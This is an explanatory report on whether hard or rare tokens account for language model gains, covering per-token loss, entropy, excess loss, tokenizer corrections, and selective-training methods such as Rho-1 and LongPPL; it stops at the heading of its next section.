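# Do rare, hard-to-predict tokens drive what a language model learns?

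## What per-token loss measures and what an average hides

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, which it processes as tokens, usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that, at each position, it gives more probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning later turn into an assistant that answers questions and writes code.

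Developers usually report pretraining progress as one number, the average loss, which is the model's mean prediction error on a sample of text it did not train on. This average combines tokens that differ greatly in difficulty. Most are easy. After "the United States of", almost any model puts nearly all its probability on "America". Some tokens, such as the digits of a serial number, are close to noise. A minority, such as the result of a calculation, start out hard and become much easier to predict as models improve. Researchers disagree on whether this minority accounts for the growth of capabilities, especially reasoning. The answer matters for choosing training text, for reinforcement learning, for forecasting what the next model will be able to do, and for attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text.

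### From one probability to an average

Take a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T. At position t the model has read everything before it, written x_{<t}, and has given some probability q to the token that in fact follows. The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell_t = -\ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 nats, one given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.61. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats, and the loss has no upper limit. A single token given a probability of zero therefore makes the average loss infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could surely build a very capable model that never outputs the letter "Z", and that its perplexity,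 a measure built on the average loss, would be infinite.

The average loss is the mean over the text, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for each other token to be predicted. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. In practice, average loss, cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss and log-perplexity are names for this same quantity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

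Per-token loss can also be read as a measure of compression. A good predictor can encode likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in many, so a lower average loss means a shorter encoding of the same text. For this reason, Pachocki (2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure covers only pretraining and, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

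Nothing in the formula reflects importance. A comma has the same weight as the last line of a proof.

### Irreducible loss and the model's own error

A token can have a high loss because the text is uncertain at that point, or because the model lacks something that would have made the token predictable. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was", which may be followed by "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". Even a very skilled reader can't tell from those words alone which one the writer chose.

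To make this exact, suppose that there is a true distribution p over the next word, the one that human writers follow in that context. The model has its own distribution q. Its expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{1}{q(w)} \;=\; \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The left side is the expected loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text at that point, called the irreducible loss because it does not depend on q and no change to the model can lower it. The last term is the model's own error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. Pretraining makes progress only by shrinking this term.

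Suppose writers continue "The food was" with "delicious" 50% of the time, "expensive" 30% and "bland" 20%. A perfect predictor assigns these same probabilities, and its expected loss is 1.03 nats, which is the irreducible loss. A poor model that assigns the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has an expected loss of 1.89 nats, of which 0.86 is its own error. If the writer chooses "bland", however, the perfect predictor has a loss of 1.61 nats on that token and the poor model only 0.22. The perfect predictor has the lower loss only when averaged over many such contexts.

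The loss on a single token does not show how much of it was avoidable. According to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), separating the loss inherent in the text from the excess requires asking humans. Tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as arithmetic, are an exception because the irreducible loss is zero and any remaining loss is the model's error. In a synthetic task of this kind, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that most answer tokens started at nearly the same high loss and ended near zero.

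A model's average loss on a corpus equals the entropy of the text plus a non-negative term, so the lowest loss in a collection of models gives a rough upper bound on the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method to estimate about 0.71 bits per byte for its texts, though the true entropy may be lower. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) separately estimates each token's "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, and its "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from noise in the text. It reports large differences between tokens. These estimates come from models and do not measure p directly.

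How much of the loss is irreducible also depends on how much context the predictor can see. A reader who has the last six pages can predict a surname introduced there with near certainty, while a reader who has only the last paragraph must guess. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows that even the best possible predictor with limited context has a loss above the entropy of the language, and that the difference is exactly the divergence between the language's distribution and the predictor's. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* measures the effect of context by scoring the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on one fixed text. Perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that nearly every prediction has at least 512 tokens of context. The added context lowers the same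 model's loss by 0.17 nats per token.

### Four measures of difficulty, and rarity

Studies of "hard" tokens rank them by different numbers, and the rankings disagree.

High loss is the simplest. The model gave little probability to the token that came. This measure mixes noise, misprints and learnable material.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's predicted distribution is before the next token is known. It is minus the sum of q ln q over the vocabulary, where q is the probability the model gives each token. Computing it requires no right answer, so researchers can measure it even on text the model is writing. Loss, by contrast, depends on the token that actually appears. *ESLM* (2025), a method of selective training (training in which only some tokens, or some more than others, count towards the loss), has one version based on entropy and another based on loss. According to *Calibration,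 Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), the entropy per word of the text an accurate model generates should be close to the model's average loss on real text. At a single token the two can differ widely. For example, when a typing error follows a confident prediction, entropy is low but loss is high.

A token's excess loss is the model's loss on it minus the loss of a reference model trained on selected good data. The subtraction is meant to cancel the irreducible part of the loss, since a token that is pure noise is hard for the reference model too. Rho-1, a selective training method from 2024, relies on excess loss. Excess loss only approximates the model's own error as defined above, because the reference model also has errors.

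Subtracting one model's per-token loss from another's can also show which tokens an improvement came from. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model whose weights started from unusually small values with one that started from standard values, on 4 billion tokens of validation text. With the small initialization, loss on most tokens changed little or rose slightly, while loss on a subset fell substantially. The study sorted the tokens into ten equal groups by the two models' mean loss and found the largest gains on moderately to highly difficult tokens. Neither model could predict the hardest tokens, which were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols. The study describes the tokens with the largest gains as ones that require reasoning and the use of context. This is plausible, but a token can have a middling loss for many reasons, and the ranking does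 not identify which ones apply.

Four invented tokens show how far the measures diverge. All figures are in nats.

| Next token | Entropy of the prediction | Loss | Loss of a stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit in a random serial number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| A misprint in a stock phrase | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| The result of a sum that only the stronger model can do | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
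| The end of a rare surname already mentioned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ranking tokens by loss puts the misprint first, and ranking them by entropy favours the serial number. Only the gap between the two models' losses picks out the sum, because the stronger model happens to be able to solve it. A problem that neither model can solve has a gap of about zero, so the gap can't distinguish it from noise.

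The surname in the last row is a rare token, meaning that it seldom occurs in the corpus, whatever the context. A rare token can still be easy to predict. Once a biography has introduced its subject, for example, the surname follows the first name almost automatically. Common words such as "even" and "odd" can be hard to predict, because choosing between them at the end of a proof can require the whole proof.

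Rare words are harder to predict on average. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with 85 million parameters and found a mean loss of 11.2 to 13.4 nats on the 20,000 rarest words, depending on vocabulary size. But these words seldom appear in running text. The 2,500 most common words made up about 74% of the corpus and nearly 75% of the total loss, so their average loss was about the same as that of the whole text. Loss on these common words also fell with model size, averaging 4.48, 3.76 and 3.38 nats in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, respectively.

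Kim concludes that larger models improve mainly on frequent words. If that holds generally, it is evidence against the idea that *rare* tokens account for the improvement. It is much weaker evidence about *hard* tokens, because a common word that is hard to predict in its context still counts as common in this tally. Below, "hard token" means a token with high loss in its context, except where a study uses another measure.

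These numbers all measure how hard a token is to predict, but a token's value as context for later tokens may be quite different. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) compared two kinds of noise in text. At 128 matched positions, the mean loss was 4.0 for the original tokens, 6.6 for plausible substitutes chosen by a language model, and 17.4 for random substitutes. The plausible substitutes were much easier to predict than the random ones, but they were no better as context for later tokens. A method that keeps or drops tokens by their own loss does not account for their value as context.

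### One average, two different changes

Consider an invented text of 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Loss on each | Probability given to the right token | Total loss | Share of all loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | 95% | 35 | 5% |
| 200 | 1 | 37% | 200 | 31% |
| 90 | 4 | 1.8% | 360 | 56% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.7% | 50 | 8% |

The total loss is 645 nats and the average is 0.645. Suppose that the ten hardest tokens are the answers to ten mathematics problems, and that a new model reduces the loss on each from 5 to 0.5. The probability of each right answer rises from less than 1% to 61%. The total falls by 45 nats, and the average falls to 0.600.

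Suppose instead that the new model is no better at mathematics but slightly better at ordinary wording, so that the loss on each of the 200 middling tokens falls from 1 to 0.775. Their probability rises from 37% to 46%. The total loss again falls by 45, and the average to 0.600. In both cases, perplexity falls from 1.91 to 1.82. Someone who sees only the average therefore cannot tell whether the model has learned to solve the problems.

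The 0.045 is not negligible either. OpenAI has published the average loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, a drop of 0.045 would take about two years. The 0.045 was measured on different text, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

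The table also shows why tokens with a large share of the loss need not account for a large share of the progress. The 90 tokens with a loss of 4 hold more than half of the total, but if they are serial numbers, that loss is irreducible and they can't contribute to any future decline. Perfect prediction of all 700 easy tokens would take only 0.035 off the average. In that case, any larger improvement would have to come from the tokens between these two groups, and the ones that can still improve cannot be identified from the average.

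### Why tokenizers make averages hard to compare

The average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because it determines how many tokens the text has. Suppose one model reads a rare word as a single token with a loss of 6, and another reads it as three tokens with losses of 5, 0.8 and 0.2. Both models give the word the same probability, since the losses total 6 in each case, but the average per token is 6 for the first model and 2 for the second.

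Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models cuts it into 288,768 tokens and that of the Mixtral models into 328,704, or 13.8% more. Their correction spreads a model's total loss over a common number of tokens. If model B needs n_B tokens where the yardstick model A needs n_A, then

$$\text{corrected perplexity of B} = (\text{perplexity of B})^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

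This correction raises Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99, the largest change among the models tested, and Google's Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90. Mixtral is well ahead before the correction, but Gemma is slightly ahead after it. To avoid the problem, one can divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, or add up the losses on the pieces of each word, as Kim does.

Such corrections fix the average, but they don't determine which tokens are hard or how many there are. In the rare-word example, one tokenizer produces a single token, which is hard, while the other produces three, only one of which is hard. A statement such as "a tenth of the tokens account for most of the improvement" therefore applies to a particular tokenizer, and the fraction may change with another.

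The same problem affects the loss curves that AI companies have begun to publish. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Anthropic's curve uses different data and different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

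### What "drive" can mean

The statement that hard tokens drive capabilities runs together three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that hard tokens account for most of the drop in loss between a weaker model and a stronger one. Researchers can check this using only the per-token losses of both models on the same text. In the invented example, the claim is true of the model that learned mathematics but false of the one that improved its wording.

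Another claim, about training, is that learning from hard tokens produces the capability. A breakdown of loss by token can't establish this, because all tokens train the same parameters. A model might get better at answering mathematics problems because of what it learned from thousands of easier tokens in the worked solutions. Testing the claim requires an experiment that changes which tokens count in training and then measures what the model can do.

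The remaining claim is that when a model writes an answer, a few tokens may decide whether the answer is right, and everything after them follows more or less mechanically. These may not be the tokens with the highest loss in ordinary text. The way to test this is to intervene at particular tokens while the model writes and see whether the outcome changes.

Loss may not be concentrated on the decisive token, even when an expert can identify that token in advance. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of texts that differed in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The differing words influenced perplexity more than other words did, but in the two grammar tasks they explained at most half of the difference in perplexity between the texts. The rest was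 spread over other tokens. Models could also score well on a task without showing the expected pattern. The study covers a handful of linguistic tasks and models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it does not refute any of the three claims about reasoning. But its results mean that a correct choice is not sufficient evidence that the model's loss was concentrated on the word that mattered.

The rest of this report compares three competing views. The first is that a minority of tokens accounts for the gains, and the rest of the text is either already easy or not worth learning. The second is that models learn tokens one after another, at different points in training or scale. On this view, the average loss declines smoothly because it sums many separate steps, and today's hard tokens are simply the next ones models will learn. The third is that average loss is enough, because these models' intelligence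 comes from better prediction of text as a whole, and there is little to gain from singling out particular tokens.

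## The case that a minority of tokens carries the gains

On this view, a good model has little left to learn from most of a text. Its further progress, especially in reasoning, comes from a limited set of hard but learnable tokens. The view began as an argument about what prediction requires. Researchers later tracked the loss on individual tokens, trained models on selected ones, and built evaluation measures that exclude the rest.

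### The last fractions of a bit

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had been trained only to predict text, but it could do arithmetic and translation from a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) tries to explain why prediction should lead to such abilities. The essay measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is 0.69 nats.

A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Below 3 bits the model has learned which words tend to appear together, and at about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. These early improvements are large because they apply to nearly every character. Later improvements are small on average because the model still errs only in uncommon situations.

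Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't connect names with pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal probability and loses one bit on the choice. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character (Branwen puts it at under 0.02). A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but correcting it barely lowers the average loss. Contradictions over longer stretches, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

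People who guess the next character of a text reach about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen estimated in 2020 that models were still more than 0.4 bits away. He argued that this gap had to consist of what models could not yet do, such as reasoning about causes or following the schemes of a dozen people at a dinner. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can close the gap only by learning these abilities. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that developers work ever harder for ever smaller drops in loss, but that these drops could be disproportionately valuable.

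Branwen placed the value in problems that are neither very rare nor very common. These are similar but not identical, so they reward learning a general method. A very rare problem may have too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answer, and a very common one rewards learning a separate routine just for it.

He also listed reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from prediction might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning logic. GPT-3's abilities persuaded him that neither had happened. Still, his argument concerns a model that already predicts text as well as humans do. It does not show which tokens account for a smaller drop in loss, say from 1.2 to 1.1 bits, and a model could achieve part of that drop by memorising names and dates. Researchers had to look at individual tokens to find out which ones were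 responsible.

### What happens to single tokens in training

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) took TinyLlama, a pretrained open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved a copy of the model after every billion tokens and computed each copy's loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's successive losses and sorted the tokens by how much the loss changed from the start of the line to its end.

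| Group | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | Fitted loss fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | Fitted loss rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Low throughout | Changed by at most 0.2, and ended at or below the average loss | 51% |
| High throughout | Changed by at most 0.2, and ended above the average loss | 11% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that the model improves notably on only a select group of tokens, that it had already learned about half of all tokens, and that the persistently hard ones are probably noise. Many of the tokens they inspected whose loss kept fluctuating came from messy text such as timetables, bibliographic references and gibberish.

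The group names can mislead. A token counts as "high to low" whether its loss fell from 6.0 to 5.7 or from 0.3 to 0.05. The 26% is also a share of tokens, not of the improvement. If each of these tokens improved by only slightly more than 0.2, together they would lower the average loss by about 0.05. The 62% of tokens in the two "throughout" groups could lower it by up to 0.12 without any of them changing group. The 26% may well account for more of the improvement than the 62%, but the classification alone doesn't show that.

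### Choosing examples that can still be learned

If a model can still improve on only some tokens, it makes sense to concentrate training on those. Choosing the tokens with the highest loss is a poor way to find them, because they include most of the noise. Lin and colleagues took their solution from earlier work, mostly on images.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, asked which training example would most reduce a model's loss on a separate holdout set. Trying out every candidate would cost far too much, so they derived a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has already trained on, H the holdout set, and (x, y) a candidate example, such as a picture x with its label y. Bayes' rule gives

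$$\ln p(H \mid D, (x,y)) \;=\; \ln p(H \mid D) \;+\; \big[\,\ell(y \mid x; D) - \ell(y \mid x; D, H)\,\big]$$

where ℓ(y | x; D) is the loss on the label for a model trained on D. The term ln p(H | D) is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one with the largest difference in the brackets. In other words, an example helps to predict the holdout set exactly as much as the holdout set helps to predict the example.

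Exact Bayesian learning isn't feasible for neural networks, so Mindermann and colleagues used ordinary training. They also replaced the second loss with that of a small model trained only on the holdout set. At each step their algorithm, RHO-LOSS (for "reducible holdout loss"), draws a large random batch, computes the difference for every example in it, and trains on the examples where it is largest. An example the model has already learned scores low because its first loss is small. Mislabelled examples and outliers unlike anything in the holdout set also score low, because the small model can't predict them either.

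In controlled experiments, selection by raw loss overwhelmingly picked examples whose labels the researchers had corrupted. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million unreliably labeled clothing pictures from the web, RHO-LOSS reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The step count leaves out the compute used to score the examples that the algorithm rejects. An earlier workshop version, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), described the best examples as "just right", meaning neither too easy nor too hard.

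### How Rho-1 selects tokens

Rho-1 applies the same subtraction to single tokens of text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small body of good text. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues used 0.5 billion tokens, partly text that GPT models had generated and partly curated collections.
2. Run the reference model over the large training corpus and record its loss on every token.
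3. In each training batch, compute every token's excess loss from the current model's loss and the recorded one.
4. Rank the tokens by excess loss and update the model using only the top share k.

Writing ℓ_θ for the loss of the model in training and ℓ_ref for that of the reference model, the excess loss and the training objective over N tokens are

$$\Delta_t = \ell_\theta(x_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x_t), \qquad\qquad L_{\text{selective}} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } k \text{ by } \Delta} \ell_\theta(x_t)$$

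The model still receives every token as context, but only tokens in the top share count towards the loss. Because the ranking uses the current model's loss, the selection changes as training proceeds.

Lin and colleagues set k at 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B, a larger open model, so both models train on most of the tokens. In their own classification, the groups other than "low throughout" make up 49% of tokens. If the training text has similar proportions, a rule that keeps 60% must also keep some tokens that the model already predicts well, amounting to at least 11% of the text. Rho-1 therefore works by discarding a minority of tokens rather than by finding a small set that produces all the gains.

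The reference model also differs from the one in RHO-LOSS, which was trained on a random sample of the same kind of data. Here curated text replaces H, so by the same algebra, excess loss estimates how much training on a token would improve prediction of the *curated text*. A token can then score highly because it resembles that text, whether or not it involves any reasoning.

### The benchmark gains and where they came from

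Lin and colleagues compared selective training with ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. They tested the models on nine sets of mathematics problems, with a few worked examples in each prompt. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Tokens that count | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine |
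|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | All | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Top 60% | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | All | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Top 70% | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

Selective training adds no text to the main corpus, yet it matched the baseline's accuracy 5 to 10 times faster. The 7-billion-parameter version came close to DeepSeekMath, a specialised model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens, which scored 64.1 on GSM8K and 34.2 on MATH. In a separate run on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, selection raised TinyLlama's average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points, with gains of more than 10 points in code and mathematics.

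The model got better at mathematics during training, even though its loss rose significantly on the unselected tokens, which made up a substantial part of the text. This is evidence against equating ability with average loss.

But much of the gain seems to come from the curated data. In one control, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, so that no better text guided the selection. They then dropped the tokens on which this model had a high loss or a high entropy. The average over six of the mathematics tests rose by 3.3 points, from 21.5 to 24.8, compared with a gain of 22.6 points when the reference model was trained on curated data. The benefit also shrank when both the selectively trained models and the ordinary ones received further training on 69,000 solved problems and could run code. On MATH, TinyLlama then scored 40.6 with selection and 38.4 without,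 and Mistral scored 51.8 and 48.4. Selective training seems to have taught the models some of what they would have learned from the solved problems anyway.

The control without curated data is also the study's most direct test of raw difficulty. When Lin and colleagues ranked tokens by the reference model's loss alone and dropped the hardest 30%, the average score rose from 21.5 to 23.9. When they dropped the hardest half, it fell to 20.7. The hardest 30% seem to be mostly noise, while the next 20% seem to include tokens the model needs. That second group is close to where Branwen had placed the problems that reward a general method.

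Lin and colleagues also plotted mathematics accuracy against loss at five points during training. Accuracy rose as loss fell on the selected tokens and rose on the unselected ones. They inferred that training on unselected tokens may be harmful. The plot is weak support for this, because accuracy and both losses change steadily during a run, and the method does not train on the unselected tokens.

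The main experiments start from models that had already finished pretraining, so they test continued training on a chosen subject, not whether a model could learn language from scratch this way. Lin and colleagues didn't test models above 7 billion parameters or train on more than 100 billion tokens, and they noted that very large models might learn to focus on useful text without help. A weaker reference model also helped much less. When TinyLlama served as the reference for Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, the GSM8K score rose only from 28.4 to 29.8. Later selective-training methods, such as ESLM, changed the scoring rule.

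### Gains without any selection

Rho-1 chooses in advance which tokens the model learns, so it cannot show which tokens improve most when a model trains on all of them. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, both models trained on all tokens. As described above, the one with small starting weights improved most on moderately to highly difficult tokens and less on the hardest ones.

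How strong this evidence is depends on the measure. For each token, the study divides the difference between the two models' probabilities by their average:

$$\Delta^{\text{sym}} p_t = \frac{2\,(p_{\text{small}} - p_{\text{standard}})}{p_{\text{small}} + p_{\text{standard}}} = 2\tanh\!\left(\frac{g_t}{2}\right)$$

Here g_t is how much small initialization lowered the loss on that token, in nats. The second form follows from the first because the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of g_t. For small improvements the measure nearly equals g_t, but it never exceeds 2. An improvement of 1 nat gives 0.92, and one of 5 nats gives only 1.97. So the measure understates large improvements on a few tokens, and its averages can't be added up to give each group's share of the total drop in loss.

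Gains on easy tokens are low partly because small losses leave little room for a difference. If the two models' losses on a token average 0.05, they can differ by at most 0.1. The comparison among the harder groups is more informative. The hardest tokens had the most room to improve, but the gain was largest on less difficult tokens within those groups.

In the study's worked example, a short derivation about a quadratic function, the tokens with clear gains included the derivative, the condition that it equals zero, and the resulting critical point, all of which a reader would have to infer. The benchmark gains are less specific to reasoning. With small initialization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 2.7 to 7.6 on GSM8K and from 6.0 to 10.0 on 500 MATH problems. It improved about as much on TriviaQA, which asks for facts (8.8 to 13.0), and on HellaSwag, which asks for the likely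 continuation of everyday scenes (38.7 to 43.4). On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it improved only from 28.2 to 29.5. The middling-hard tokens may include many facts as well as inferences.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

Another test of the view is whether loss on a few well-chosen tokens predicts ability better than loss on all of them. Models that read long documents are a good case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but that several groups found perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood those texts.

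Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem with perplexity to averaging over all tokens. They began with LongEval, a test in which the model must find the number in one of many lines, each labeled with words. Most tokens of the expected answer repeat the question, and only the number requires the long text. In two models, accuracy correlated strongly with perplexity on the number but hardly at all with perplexity on the other tokens.

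Ordinary documents don't come with such labels, so Fang and colleagues devised a test for each token. A strong model predicts the token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the most recent part of it, which in the main experiments was 4,096 tokens. The token counts as a key token if it meets both of these conditions:

$$\ln p(x_t \mid \text{full}) - \ln p(x_t \mid \text{recent}) > 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln p(x_t \mid \text{full}) > -2$$

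The first condition requires the distant text to multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4. The second requires a probability above 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even then. Like excess loss, the rule subtracts one loss from another to find tokens that are hard to predict in one setting but predictable in a better one. On LongEval, it separated the answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

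LongPPL is perplexity computed on the key tokens only. Fang and colleagues calculated it for a range of models on 50 government reports, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large open model, to select the key tokens for every model. They then correlated the results with scores on three long-context benchmarks. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks, such as summarising and answering questions over several documents, while LongEval and RULER use artificial retrieval tasks. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

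| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL (key tokens only) | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

This is the clearest case in which a minority of tokens predicts an ability that the average does not. The case is a favourable one because the benchmarks test the use of distant text and the rule selects tokens that depend on it. The result also depends heavily on a sharp cut-off. Weighting tokens smoothly by the same kind of benefit gives far weaker correlations, as the middle row shows.

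Tokens other than the key tokens also benefit from distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted every token whose prediction improved at all when the context doubled in length, and found that more than 40% of tokens did in almost all settings. This is compatible with there being few key tokens, because many tokens can improve slightly while a few improve a great deal. A measure that relies on few tokens also becomes noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that texts with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable LongPPL values, some extremely large, and excludes those texts.

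Fang and colleagues also applied the idea to training with a method called LongCE. It multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its probability given the full text to its probability given only the recent text, capped at 5. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long books for 200 steps. Ordinary loss gave scores of 24 on LongEval and 42.7 on RULER, while LongCE gave 46 and 49.7. The difference was small on the more realistic LongBench, 26.9 against 28.2. When they trained on scientific papers instead of books, LongCE's advantage on LongEval after 200 steps was only 2 points. Emphasising the key tokens thus helped most with retrieval, the skill needed to predict those tokens.

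### A case where the plain average did better

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite ranking in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K problems with solutions written in 14 styles, to find out which properties of the solutions predicted the resulting model's accuracy on GSM8K and five variants of it. Some solutions gave only the answer, some explained it briefly or at length, some were programs, and some contained irrelevant steps.

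The plain perplexity of the solutions, measured with the model before fine-tuning, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, where a positive value means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. LongPPL reached only 0.60 with 64 tokens of recent text and 0.62 with 256. The best predictor, at 0.93, was intrinsic dimensionality, the smallest number of trainable parameters the model needed to reach a set accuracy on the training problems.

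This does not overturn the result of Fang and colleagues, who compared different models on the same documents. Prasad and colleagues compared different training texts under one model, and their texts were short. In six of the 14 styles, the average solution had fewer than 256 tokens, which leaves little distant text for any token to depend on. Prasad and colleagues themselves suggest this as a possible explanation. Their result does show that tokens selected for one ability can be the wrong ones for another, in which case the average may be the safer measure.

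Average perplexity was also an unreliable guide to accuracy in the same experiment. Brief explanations had a perplexity of 2.73, and the model trained on them reached an overall accuracy of 32.6%. Adding eight steps to each explanation that were easy to predict but irrelevant to the problem raised perplexity only to 2.86, while accuracy fell to 11.7%. For the smaller Gemma-3 1B, the correlation of plain perplexity with accuracy was 0.63. On a set of puzzles such as rotating a coloured cube, it was −1.00, a complete reversal, though that comparison covered only four styles.

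### What "drive" means for each result

The first claim is that hard tokens account for most of the drop in loss between a weaker and a stronger model. The small-initialization study comes closest to testing this. It found uneven gains that peaked among fairly difficult tokens, which fits the claim, but its measure does not show what share of the drop those tokens account for. The 26% from Rho-1 is not such a share either. A direct test would calculate the difference in loss on every token, group the tokens by difficulty, and add up the differences in each group. Until someone reports these totals for large models, a statement like "a tenth of the tokens account for most of the progress" remains a guess.

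There is stronger evidence that learning from certain tokens produces an ability, because Rho-1 and LongCE changed which tokens counted in training and then tested the models. Both show that the choice of tokens can matter a great deal for a particular skill. Rho-1 favours tokens that a model trained on curated text predicts better than the current model does, and LongCE favours tokens that distant text makes easier to predict, so neither selects tokens for being hard. When Lin and colleagues used raw difficulty, they got an improvement by removing the hardest tokens. The view holds up only for learnable tokens relevant to a given goal, and in Rho-1 these made up more than half of the text.

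None of these studies intervened while a model was writing, so they don't directly test whether a few tokens decide if its answer is right. The LongEval number is the closest example, but it decides the outcome by design because it is the answer. Multi-step reasoning has no such obvious deciding token. Researchers have tested forking tokens as candidates, which are the high-entropy points where a model's reasoning can go different ways.

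## The case that tokens are learned one after another

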